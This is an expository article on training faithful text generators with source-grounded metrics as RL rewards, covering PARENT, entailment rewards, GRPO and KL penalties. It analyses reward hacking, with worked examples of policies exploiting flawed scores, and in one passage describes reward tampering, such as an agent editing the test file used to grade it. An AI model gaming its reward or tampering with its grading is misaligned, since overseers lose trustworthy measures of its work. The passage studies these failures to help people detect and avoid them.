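# Using source-grounded metrics as rewards to train faithful language models

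## Faithfulness, metrics and how a score becomes a reward

Language models often write from a source, for example to summarise a news article, describe a table, or answer a question from passages that a search engine has returned. They also often add information that the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built automatic metrics that compare an output with its source and return a score. They usually use these source-grounded metrics to compare finished systems, but the score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model to raise a numerical reward. The hope is that a model with a high faithfulness score will also write faithfully.

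That hope needs checking, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality it is meant to measure, and training reinforces whatever made it rise. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) noted that two early projects, from 2018 and 2019, trained summarisers with rewards of this kind but did not evaluate whether the summaries became more faithful.

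### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and the journalist's one-sentence summary places the election in 2016. The date is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so the summary is factual on this point but not faithful. A summary can also be faithful without being factual, if it repeats an error in the article.

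A model can hallucinate using only material from the source. One model's summary of the same article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article names Khan as a likely rival candidate and mentions the mayoralty many times, so the model had combined these details into a claim the article does not support.

Maynez and colleagues would accept an unsupported statement if it is true and improves the summary, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Accepting such statements would have made little difference for the models they tested, because over 90% of the material those models added from outside the article was wrong. Checking faithfulness requires only the source, whereas checking factuality requires evidence from elsewhere, usually from a search, and can be no more reliable than the search results.

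### What the metrics compare

The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference text that a person wrote for the same input. ROUGE, from summarisation, counts shared single words and pairs, and the longest common subsequence. Neither metric uses the source text. One summary of the Goldsmith article said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, which got the party, the first name and the result wrong. It still scored 45.7 out of 100 on the single-word version of ROUGE, compared with 66.7 for a sound summary.

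A metric can reduce this problem by measuring overlap with the source as well as the reference. PARENT, a 2019 metric for descriptions of tables, does this, so a description isn't judged only against a reference that may not match the table.

Entailment classifiers don't use a reference. One text entails another if a reader of the first can conclude that the second is true, and a classifier trained on labelled sentence pairs can estimate the probability that a source entails an output. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a model can get a perfect score by copying that sentence. They advise pairing entailment with a metric that uses a reference.

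Long answers need to be scored in smaller parts, because one verdict on several hundred words conveys little. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes the common evaluation procedure. A language model splits the answer into small checkable claims, a search finds documents related to each claim, and a second model call decides whether the documents support it. The score is the share of claims that are supported. Errors can enter at each step.

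The most flexible option is a language-model judge. The developer gives a general model the output, the source and a set of instructions or criteria, and asks for a grade. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences then carry over into the score. Whichever kind of metric a developer picks, the model or program that issues the reward during training is called the verifier.

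### Why not simply imitate good references?

The standard way to teach a model to summarise is imitation. Developers collect sources with human-written reference summaries and train the model to raise the probability of each word in the reference, whether or not the source supports it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training methods by the weight they give each example. In imitation, that weight is 1 for every reference, good or bad.

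This matters because references can contain details that the source doesn't support. XSum pairs each of its 226,711 BBC articles with a reference, the introductory sentence that the article's journalist wrote. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine 500 of these pairs, and in 76.9% of the references all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. A model that imitates these divergent references learns to add details from outside the article, which it mostly guesses because it lacks the journalist's knowledge.

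Divergent references are only part of the cause. Distortions of the article's own content, like the promotion of Sadiq Khan, appeared in 7.4% of the references but in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries, so many of the models' errors of this kind were not learned from the references.

Reinforcement learning replaces the references with the model's own outputs, and the fixed weight with a score. The model under training is called the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over outputs. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$ (which includes the source, if there is one), $R(x,y)$ for the reward, and $\pi_0$ for the anchor model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual objective, in the form that Chen and colleagues give, is to maximise

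$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the outputs that the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. If the policy has come to produce some output ten times as often as the anchor model did, that output contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average, and with $\beta = 0.04$ it must earn about 0.09 of extra reward to pay for itself. (Most papers call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference texts.)

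*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critique of recent methods for training models to reason, explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which a learned reward model was trained, where that model is accurate. The paper drops the penalty because its tasks are mathematics problems, where a fixed rule checks the final answer and should stay accurate whatever the policy writes. Most faithfulness metrics rely on learned models, so this reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to them.

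### Policy gradients and GRPO

A claim checker comes with no formula for how each word of an answer affects the score. Policy-gradient methods do without one. The trainer samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, the score one would expect for that prompt. It then changes the model's parameters to make better-than-expected outputs more probable and worse-than-expected outputs less probable, in proportion to the difference. In symbols, the parameters move along the average of

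$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the baseline and the bracket is called the advantage.

Methods differ in how they get the baseline. PPO, the long-standing default, trains a second network to predict it, often one about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues removed that network in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt (64 in their experiments) and uses their average reward as the baseline.

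Suppose a model writes four summaries of one article and a metric scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, and subtracting it from each score gives advantages of +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The update makes the first summary more probable and the last less probable, while the middle two do not contribute to the update. In the basic version, every word of a summary gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in the highest-scoring summary becomes more probable along with the rest of it.

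The original method then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is about 0.21, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If another article's four summaries score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and the scaled advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A gap of 0.02, which may be only noise in the metric, changes the policy as much as a gap of 0.6. Pass-or-fail rewards have a similar problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a group of eight outputs in which seven get the same reward and one differs. If the one that differs is a failure, its scaled advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure in an even split.

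*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes to drop the division and use the plain difference from the mean. It also argues against a second normalisation in GRPO, which averages over the length of each output. This averaging gives a long bad answer a smaller penalty per word than a short bad one, and in the paper's experiments outputs kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Anyone rewarding long factual answers may therefore get padding from the training formula as well as from the metric.

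### Ranking outputs is harder than ranking systems

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction, stresses that a GRPO advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with others for the same prompt. If a metric scores every summary of an article 0.2 too high, subtracting the mean cancels the error. A metric that gives all the summaries the same score provides no training signal. The metric needs to put the outputs for one prompt in the right order and roughly the right distance apart.

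Researchers have often validated metrics on an easier task, ranking whole systems by their average scores. In the tables of Maynez and colleagues, an entailment classifier put five of the six possible pairs of four summarization systems in the same order as the human annotators. The remaining pair differed by less than one percentage point in human-judged faithfulness. Single-word ROUGE ordered three of the six pairs correctly. On individual summaries, the classifier's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.431 with the human faithfulness labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was still the best of the metrics they tried; ROUGE and its relatives stayed below 0.2. Four systems make a small sample, and the correlation covers summaries of many different articles, so it does not directly measure how well the classifier orders several summaries of one article, which is what GRPO requires.

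The gap between the two levels comes mostly from averaging. Suppose a metric's error on a single output has a standard deviation of 0.2, and errors are independent and roughly normal. Averaging over 500 outputs reduces that standard deviation to about 0.009, so the metric will almost always correctly rank two systems whose true quality differs by 0.05. It will correctly rank two single outputs that differ by the same amount only about 57% of the time.

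Training also averages over thousands of groups, so random errors in the metric largely cancel out, though they slow learning. Errors that go with some feature of the text accumulate instead. If an entailment classifier scores copied sentences a little too high, for example, the error favours copying in every group, and the updates add up. A single correlation coefficient is therefore an incomplete description of a reward, because it doesn't distinguish errors that mostly slow learning from errors that push the policy in a consistent direction.

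### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the quality it stands for stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Wang and colleagues word as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

Reward hacking has been hard to define formally. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises their result that, if any policy is allowed, including ones that choose at random, a proxy that varies at all is unhackable only if it is a rescaled version of the true reward. Every faithfulness metric is therefore hackable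 under this definition, so it cannot be used to tell useful metrics from useless ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define hacking relative to a base policy, the behaviour that a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Their clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is to reduce total commuting time. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. After reinforcement learning maximised average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes took longer than at the start. For text, the natural base policy is the anchor model. This definition is stricter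 than the ordinary usage above, which also counts a policy as hacking if its reward rises while its quality stays the same.

Some writers also use "reward hacking" for reward tampering, which is a different behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, such as rewriting the code that computes the reward or corrupting the information it receives. They exclude the gaming of a reward function from the term. An agent that edits the test file used to grade its program is tampering, whereas a summariser that copies the article's first sentence is exploiting a flawed score from a classifier that works exactly as built. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, prefer the term "reward gaming" to keep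 the two apart. A policy that can only emit text for a fixed metric to score has little opportunity to tamper, and making the scoring program more secure would not prevent the exploits open to it.

### Why validation on ordinary outputs is not enough

A properly validated metric can still fail as a reward, because training changes the outputs it scores. Using the metric only to choose among existing outputs is milder and can work. Maynez and colleagues took the summaries that four systems had written for each article and kept the one with the highest entailment score. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE fell, which is unsurprising because three of the four systems scored well below the best on it. Among four ordinary candidates, a high entailment score was decent evidence of faithfulness.

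Reinforcement learning selects for high scores much more strongly. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective given earlier, each output's probability would be its probability under the anchor model multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that one in a thousand of the anchor model's outputs has a defect that the metric mistakenly scores 1.0, and that everything else scores 0.6. A validation set of a thousand ordinary outputs would contain about one defective output, and the metric could score all the others correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a defective output relative to the rest rises by a factor of $e^{4} \approx 55$, and defective outputs make up about 5% of what the policy writes. With $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and they make up about 96%. Real training stops short of the optimum and real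 scores are less uniform, but a defect too rare to show up in validation can still come to dominate the outputs.

Pang and colleagues conclude that a learned reward improves a generator reliably only while the sampled texts resemble the data behind the reward, and they call for manual inspection of the generator's outputs after training. The KL penalty limits how far the texts can drift. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty for departing from the base policy can guarantee some improvement in the true reward, and that the better the proxy correlates with the true reward, the smaller the penalty needed. Their theory, however, favours a measure of distance other than the KL divergence. The penalty can also hold back real improvements. In the same calculation, the larger $\beta$ would have held those rare outputs to 5% even if they had scored 1.0 because they really were better.

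## PARENT: a metric that reads both the table and the reference

Table descriptions are a simple first case because the source is short and a person can check a sentence against it in seconds. The usual test bed is WikiBio, a set of 728,321 infoboxes (the boxes of facts beside Wikipedia articles), each automatically paired with the first sentence of its article, which serves as the reference. Wikipedia's editors didn't write those sentences to describe the infoboxes, so many of them diverge from the tables. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge whether a table supported everything in its reference, and by majority vote 62% of the references contained something unsupported. That figure is approximate because people differ about what one may infer from a table, and the workers' agreement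 was only fair.

One of these infoboxes gives the dates and places of Michael Dahlquist's birth and death and lists him as a drummer. The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the infobox doesn't mention. Dhingra and colleagues made up three outputs to show how such additions affect a metric. BLEU gave its highest score, 0.79, to a sentence that put Dahlquist in "the California band Grateful Dead", because the sentence has the same structure as the reference. A correct sentence, which called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, got 0.73. PARENT, the metric they propose, gave the false sentence 0.76 and the correct one 0.84.

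### How PARENT scores a description

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and PARENT uses n-grams of one to four words. Precision measures how much of the output is acceptable, and recall measures how much of the wanted content the output includes.

Both need an estimate of whether the table supports an n-gram $g$. The simplest one is word overlap:

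$$w(g) = \frac{\text{number of words in } g \text{ that occur anywhere in the table}}{n}.$$

If a table lists "drummer" and "Seattle", the three-word phrase "drummer from Seattle" gets $w = 2/3$. Attribute names, such as "occupation", also count as table words.

For precision, let $c(g)$ be the number of times $g$ occurs in the output, and $m(g)$ the smaller of its counts in the output and the reference. Then

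$$P_n = \frac{\sum_g \big[\,m(g) + (c(g)-m(g))\,w(g)\,\big]}{\sum_g c(g)}.$$

An occurrence that matches the reference counts as 1, and any other occurrence counts as $w(g)$. The precision $P$ is the geometric mean of $P_1$ to $P_4$. A match with the reference gets full credit even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is unlikely to produce the same extra detail as the reference, such as "Silkworm", by chance.

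Recall has two parts. Reference recall measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, weighting each n-gram by its support in the table. With $r(g)$ for the count in the reference,

$$Q^{\text{ref}}_n = \frac{\sum_g m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_g r(g)\,w(g)},$$

and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is again the geometric mean over the four lengths. The single word "Silkworm" has weight 0, so an output loses nothing by omitting it. The weighting is less clean for longer runs: "drummer in Silkworm" keeps a weight of 1/3 because one of its three words is in the table.

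Table recall ignores the reference. If the table has $K$ values $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and the output is $y$,

$$Q^{\text{table}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(v_k, y)}{|v_k|},$$

where $|v_k|$ is the value's length in words and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of its words that the output contains in the same order. The final score combines everything:

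$$Q = \big(Q^{\text{ref}}\big)^{1-\lambda}\big(Q^{\text{table}}\big)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much table recall matters. Because the two recalls are multiplied, a low value of either one lowers $Q$. Dhingra and colleagues found this necessary to give low scores to systems that copied values from the table without forming sentences.

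Developers who have human ratings can tune $\lambda$ so that the metric agrees with them. Otherwise, the paper sets $\lambda$ separately for each table, making $1-\lambda$ equal to the reference's table recall. The more of its table a reference covers, the more weight it gets. On WikiBio this rule gives an average $\lambda$ of 0.6.

### A worked example

An invented infobox gives the name Ada Roe, the occupation drummer and the birthplace Seattle. The reference is "Ada Roe was a drummer in Silkworm". Output A is "Ada Roe was a drummer from Seattle", which the table supports. Output B is "Ada Roe was a drummer in Nirvana", which names a band that appears in neither the table nor the reference.

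Both outputs have seven words and get $P_1 = 6/7$. In A, five words match the reference, "Seattle" is in the table, and "from" is in neither. In B, six words match the reference, including "in", and only "Nirvana" gets no credit. B scores higher on longer n-grams because "drummer in", "a drummer in" and "was a drummer in" all occur in the reference, while A's "drummer from" gets half credit. Overall precision is 0.842 for B and 0.792 for A. B also has higher reference recall for the same reason, 0.913 to 0.772. Only table recall is higher for A, which mentions all three table values while B mentions two.

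The table below adds two more outputs. C stops after "drummer", and D is a broken sentence that stops after "in".

| Output | Precision | Reference recall | Table recall | PARENT, λ = 1/2 | PARENT, λ = 1/3 | PARENT, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "… a drummer from Seattle" | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.782 |
| B: "… a drummer in Nirvana" | 0.842 | 0.913 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.832 | 0.876 |
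| C: "… a drummer" | 1.000 | 0.772 | 0.667 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.871 |
| D: "… a drummer in" | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.667 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.954 |

With equal weights on the two recalls, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.81. Without table recall ($\lambda = 0$), B scores 0.88 and A scores 0.78, the lowest of the four, even though A is the most informative of the supported sentences. The paper's automatic rule also ranks B above A. It sets $\lambda$ to 1/3 because the reference covers two of the three entries, and A overtakes B only once $\lambda$ passes about 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the average on WikiBio, A would score 0.84 and B would score 0.80.

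So only table recall keeps the text with the invention from scoring higher, and table recall doesn't check for inventions. B scores lower because it left out Seattle, and it would have lost the same credit if it had left that place blank.

B's advantage also depends on guessing how the reference continues. If the reference had continued with "for Silkworm", B would have dropped to 0.74 at $\lambda = 0$, while A would have stayed at 0.78 and C at 0.87. A policy doesn't see the reference while it writes, so unless the phrasing is predictable, stopping early is the safer way to get a high score.

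D has the highest PARENT score at all three values of $\lambda$, although no reader would prefer it. This hardly matters when PARENT compares systems already trained by imitation, because they seldom stop mid-sentence. But during reinforcement learning a policy samples many endings, and a PARENT reward would reinforce D's.

### Agreement with human judges

To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues had 16 models describe 1,100 tables. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 choices between two sentences, weighing naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and the researchers turned the choices into one score per model. The workers preferred the best type of model to the references, which shows that the references were a poor target.

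The first set of models had four different kinds of system, from a fill-in template to a neural network that can copy words from the table. The second had 13 settings of that network, whose outputs were all fluent and differed mainly in how much information they included and how accurate it was. Each metric's scores correlated with the human scores as follows.

| Metric | Four kinds of system | Thirteen settings of one system | Average |
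|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| PARENT, automatic λ | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| PARENT, tuned λ | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.913 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would have tended to pick the worse ones. PARENT did much better, but its correlation of 0.913 with human judgements is inflated because the researchers tuned $\lambda$ on those same judgements. The untuned average of 0.838 is the fairer figure. A rival method trained a second network to extract facts from the output and checked them against the table. It reached 0.758 and was much more complex.

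Two ablations show how much PARENT's average correlation depends on the entailment weight $w(g)$ and on table recall. Without $w(g)$, only matches with the reference counted towards precision, and the correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.168. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removed table recall, and the correlation fell to 0.328. Both results are below BLEU's 0.478.

All of these correlations concern whole models. On single pairs of outputs, PARENT agreed with the human choice 59.8% of the time when it estimated entailment from word overlap, and 60.6% when it used how often words occur together in the training data. BLEU agreed 55.6% of the time, and chance is 50%. Some of the shortfall is noise in the human choices, since only one worker judged each pair. But a reward has to rank single outputs, and Dhingra and colleagues cite a warning that improving a system against a metric is meaningless if the metric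 agrees poorly with people on single outputs.

### Earlier rewards: BLEU, ROUGE and rare facts

Before PARENT appeared, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2018) had already trained a news summariser with ROUGE as the reward, and later work on tables borrowed their method. This kind of reward carries the metric's fault into training, because when a reference diverges from its source, the model gets a higher reward for diverging in the same way.

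*Towards Comprehensive Description Generation from Factual Attribute-value Tables* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) used a reward that combined BLEU with a measure of "information richness". Richness weights each word in the table by how rare the word and its attribute are, then measures the share of the total weight that the description covers. Mentioning that someone attended Kiev University raises the score more than giving a birth date, which nearly every infobox has. On WikiBio the reward was 60% BLEU and 40% richness. A separate change to the network pushed the model to attend to every attribute.

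With both changes, BLEU rose from 43.51 to 45.47 and richness from 28.21 to 37.64. Three annotators who ranked 300 biographies also put the full system ahead of two others on fluency, coverage and correctness. However, richness, like PARENT's table recall, rewards coverage without penalizing invented facts. Only the BLEU term discourages them, by comparing the output with references that also contain many invented facts.

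Some unsupported phrases survived. Liu and colleagues report that a footballer's biography might say "in the national football league" when the infobox doesn't, because many training examples contain similar wording. This also weakens the assumption behind PARENT's precision. A model is unlikely to guess "Silkworm", but it can easily guess a stock phrase, and PARENT gives that phrase full credit whenever the reference contains it.

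### Training a generator on PARENT

Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) used PARENT as a reward in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*. They trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text word by word, and Transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Both could copy words from the table. They first trained each network to imitate the references, then started reinforcement learning from its best version.

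The method is called self-critical training, and it is a policy-gradient method with an unusual baseline. For each table the network writes two descriptions. It samples one, $y^{s}$, at random from its own probabilities, and builds the other, $y^{g}$, by always taking the most probable next word. The reward is the difference

$$\text{PARENT}(y^{s}) - \text{PARENT}(y^{g}).$$

The second score is the baseline. Without it, tables with faithful references would produce large rewards whether or not the network had improved, because high scores are easy to get on those tables.

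There was no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. The researchers instead kept imitating the references while the reinforcement went on, with the mixed loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reinforcement}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}.$$

Rebuffel and colleagues first tried $\gamma = 0.9987$, the value Paulus and colleagues had proposed. PARENT rose significantly, but fluency collapsed and BLEU fell to less than half of what earlier models had achieved, a clear case of reward hacking. The paper doesn't describe the bad outputs, so we can't tell which weakness of the metric the model exploited, but fragment D above shows that PARENT can favour text that isn't a sentence.

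They settled on $\gamma = 0.9$. This makes the ratio of the reinforcement weight to the imitation weight 9 to 1, compared with about 768 to 1 at $\gamma = 0.9987$. The reinforcement term is also multiplied by the reward, which is usually small. Suppose the sampled description beats the other by 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.9987$, its log-probability gets a weight of about 0.05, and the reference's gets 0.0013. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 0.045 and 0.1, so imitation gets roughly twice the weight of reinforcement. The setting that preserved fluency therefore also kept the network learning from the references, 62% of which contain unsupported material.

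### The missing table recall

Rebuffel and colleagues left table recall out of the training reward, so it differed slightly from the metric that Dhingra and colleagues had validated. In the notation above, this means $\lambda = 0$. (Rebuffel and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the other factor, so the same setting appears in their paper as $\lambda = 1$.) They omitted recall because a good biography selects from its table, while rewarding recall encourages the model to cover every entry, and because matching every table value against every sampled output is slow.

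Both reasons are sensible, but they weaken the case for the reward. The paper justifies PARENT by its correlation of 0.913 with human judgement, against 0.478 for BLEU. The version used in training corresponds to the ablation that scored 0.328. That figure comes from ranking finished systems and doesn't predict how a reward will behave on samples from a single network. Still, it gives no reason to expect the training reward to be better than BLEU.

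In the Ada Roe example, omitting table recall reverses the update. Suppose the network's most probable description is A, and it samples B, which contains the invented band. With table recall at equal weight, B's reward is $0.810 - 0.833 = -0.023$, so training makes the invention less probable. Without table recall, the reward is $0.876 - 0.782 = +0.094$, and the invention becomes more probable. The measured results suggest that other cases in WikiBio outweighed this one.

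### What the automatic scores show

For testing, the researchers restored table recall at equal weight. The results on WikiBio were:

| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 42.80 | 78.70 | 45.16 | 55.10 |
| LSTM with reinforcement | 44.17 | 80.01 | 46.60 | 56.72 |
| Transformer | 41.09 | 80.02 | 44.31 | 54.74 |
| Transformer with reinforcement | 42.40 | 80.37 | 45.83 | 56.15 |
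| System of Liu and colleagues | 45.49 | 76.1 | 45.9 | 54.8 |

The LSTM's gain of 1.62 points is small but statistically significant. Most of the Transformer's gain came from recall, and its rise in precision was not significant, so the evidence that reinforcement reduced hallucination comes mainly from the LSTM. Rebuffel and colleagues claim a 7% improvement over the best earlier F-score, which they report as 52.81 in the text but 54.8 in the results table. Using the table's figure, the improvement is 3.5%, and the LSTM had already scored above 54.8 before reinforcement.

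PARENT was both the reward and the main test, so a higher PARENT score alone doesn't show whether the descriptions improved or were just better fitted to PARENT. The test differs slightly from the reward because it restores table recall. BLEU, which wasn't part of the reward, also rose, but it is only weakly independent evidence because BLEU and most of the training reward both count matches with the reference over runs of one to four words, though with different weights.

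Results on a second dataset, WebNLG, fit this reading. It contains small sets of facts with descriptions that crowd workers wrote for them, so its references diverge much less. The LSTM's PARENT F-score rose from 69.67 to 71.27, and its BLEU rose from 54.9 to 63.20. A reward for matching the reference should work well where the references are good. The Transformer also improved on both measures, though its PARENT precision fell from 75.17 to 75.06.

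The researchers also checked whether changes in length explained the higher score. A network could gain precision by shortening its descriptions, or recall by adding extra table values to them. The LSTM's average length on WikiBio barely changed, from 19.17 to 19.78 words, and the change in length was only weakly correlated with the change in score (0.21). Precision improved most in descriptions of more than about 30 words, where it rose from 77.76 to 80.03. Longer descriptions had been less precise than shorter ones before reinforcement, but that difference disappeared afterwards.

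Copying did increase, with the number of words taken directly from the table rising from 9.25 to 9.94 in shorter descriptions and from 11.51 to 12.05 in longer ones. Word overlap rewards copying, because a copied word always gets full credit while a paraphrase may get none. For infoboxes, copying does little harm, since a faithful sentence has to repeat the table's names, dates and occupations anyway.

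### What the human ratings show

A small human study gives better evidence. Annotators looked at 100 tables, each with three descriptions in shuffled order: the reference, the output of Liu and colleagues' system, and the output of the reinforced LSTM. They rated each description's fluency and its "factualness", meaning agreement with the table (faithfulness), and counted how many table rows it expressed.

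| Description | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
| System of Liu and colleagues | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| LSTM with reinforcement | 94% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

The 32.1% for the references agrees well with the 62% divergence Dhingra and colleagues found. The reinforced LSTM's 14-point lead over its rival is about twice the standard error for a sample of this size, so it is probably real. The lead also didn't come from including less information than the references, since the LSTM covered almost as many rows as they did. The rival covered slightly more, as expected of a system built and rewarded for coverage.

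The study doesn't show that the PARENT reward caused the lead, because the two systems differ in their networks as well as in their rewards. Human ratings of the LSTM before reinforcement would have separated the two effects, but the annotators never saw that version. The plain LSTM was already 2.6 points ahead of the rival in PARENT precision, and reinforcement added 1.3. If human ratings followed the same pattern, about two thirds of the lead would have existed without any reward.

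The comparison with the references is more reliable. About a third of the reference sentences the network learned from were faithful, and more than twice that share of the sentences it wrote were faithful. Again, it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed, because a network that learns by imitation and can copy from the table may also leave out details it cannot predict. Human judges also preferred the output of Dhingra and colleagues' best networks, which were trained without reinforcement learning, to the references.

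### Tables about several people

PARENT's word overlap doesn't measure whether a fact is matched to the right person. A basketball box score might list James Harden with 35 points and another player with 20. The sentence "James Harden scored 20 points" is false, but the table contains "James", "Harden" and "20", so those words get full credit. Table recall also adds credit for mentioning the value 20. Rebuffel and colleagues themselves call PARENT unreliable for RotoWire, a dataset of basketball games, for this reason.

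The metric would miss some errors there if used for evaluation, but this would be a bigger problem if it were used as a reward. It would score the right number the same as any other number in the table, so training on it would not teach the policy to attach numbers to the right players. The reference would help only where it mentioned the same player.

The problem is smaller when an infobox describes only one person, but it remains. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, Illinois. Calling him a drummer from Skokie would get the same credit from the table as calling him a drummer from Seattle, if the two place names have the same number of words in the table.

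### Later uses

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) included PARENT in a library of rewards for training language models. One of their tasks was ToTTo, in which a model writes a sentence about highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table. They started with a pretrained model of 220 million parameters and trained separate policies on different metrics, using a KL penalty.

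Their most useful result for this case is that policies on ToTTo learned to repeat parts of the input when anchored to the raw pretrained model, which couldn't yet do the task. The repetition was less of a problem when they first trained the model on references and used that version as the anchor. Ramamurthy and colleagues don't say which rewards produced the repetition, so we can't attribute it to PARENT in particular, although PARENT's precision does give full credit to words repeated from the table. They also suggest in the text that ToTTo is more prone to reward hacking than other tasks, but mark it in their summary table as not easily hacked.

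Another response was PARENT-T, which drops the reference and compares the output with the table alone. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defined it and used it to evaluate systems, not to train them. Its precision is the share of the output's words that occur in the table. In the Ada Roe example, four of A's seven words occur there and three of B's do, so A scores higher on precision alone, however the reference is worded.

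On the paper's dataset of longer biographies, its own model had a precision of 62.86 under PARENT and 43.52 under PARENT-T. Roughly 19 points of its PARENT precision therefore came from matching the reference, much of it presumably through common words such as "was" and "a", which seldom appear in tables. Those words also make a description readable. The list "Ada Roe drummer Seattle" has perfect precision under PARENT-T and includes every value in the table, so training a policy on that score alone would do little to encourage it to write sentences.

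## Summaries rewarded for being entailed by the article

PARENT and PARENT-T only match words, while a classifier that reads the source and the output as text can also judge how the words fit together. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used such a classifier as the reward for a summariser, without using the references during reinforcement learning. Its main dataset was XSum, where most references add something the BBC article doesn't support.

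The experiments used T5 models, an older family of Google language models, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Each model was first trained to imitate the reference summaries in XSum. This supervised version then served as both the starting policy and the anchor model.

### The reward and its two settings

The classifier is also a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on a public set of labelled text pairs. It reads the article and the summary and outputs "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed. Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability it gives to "1". The reward for a summary $y$ of article $x$ is

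$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log p(x,y) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty for a single summary, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the notation used earlier, $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

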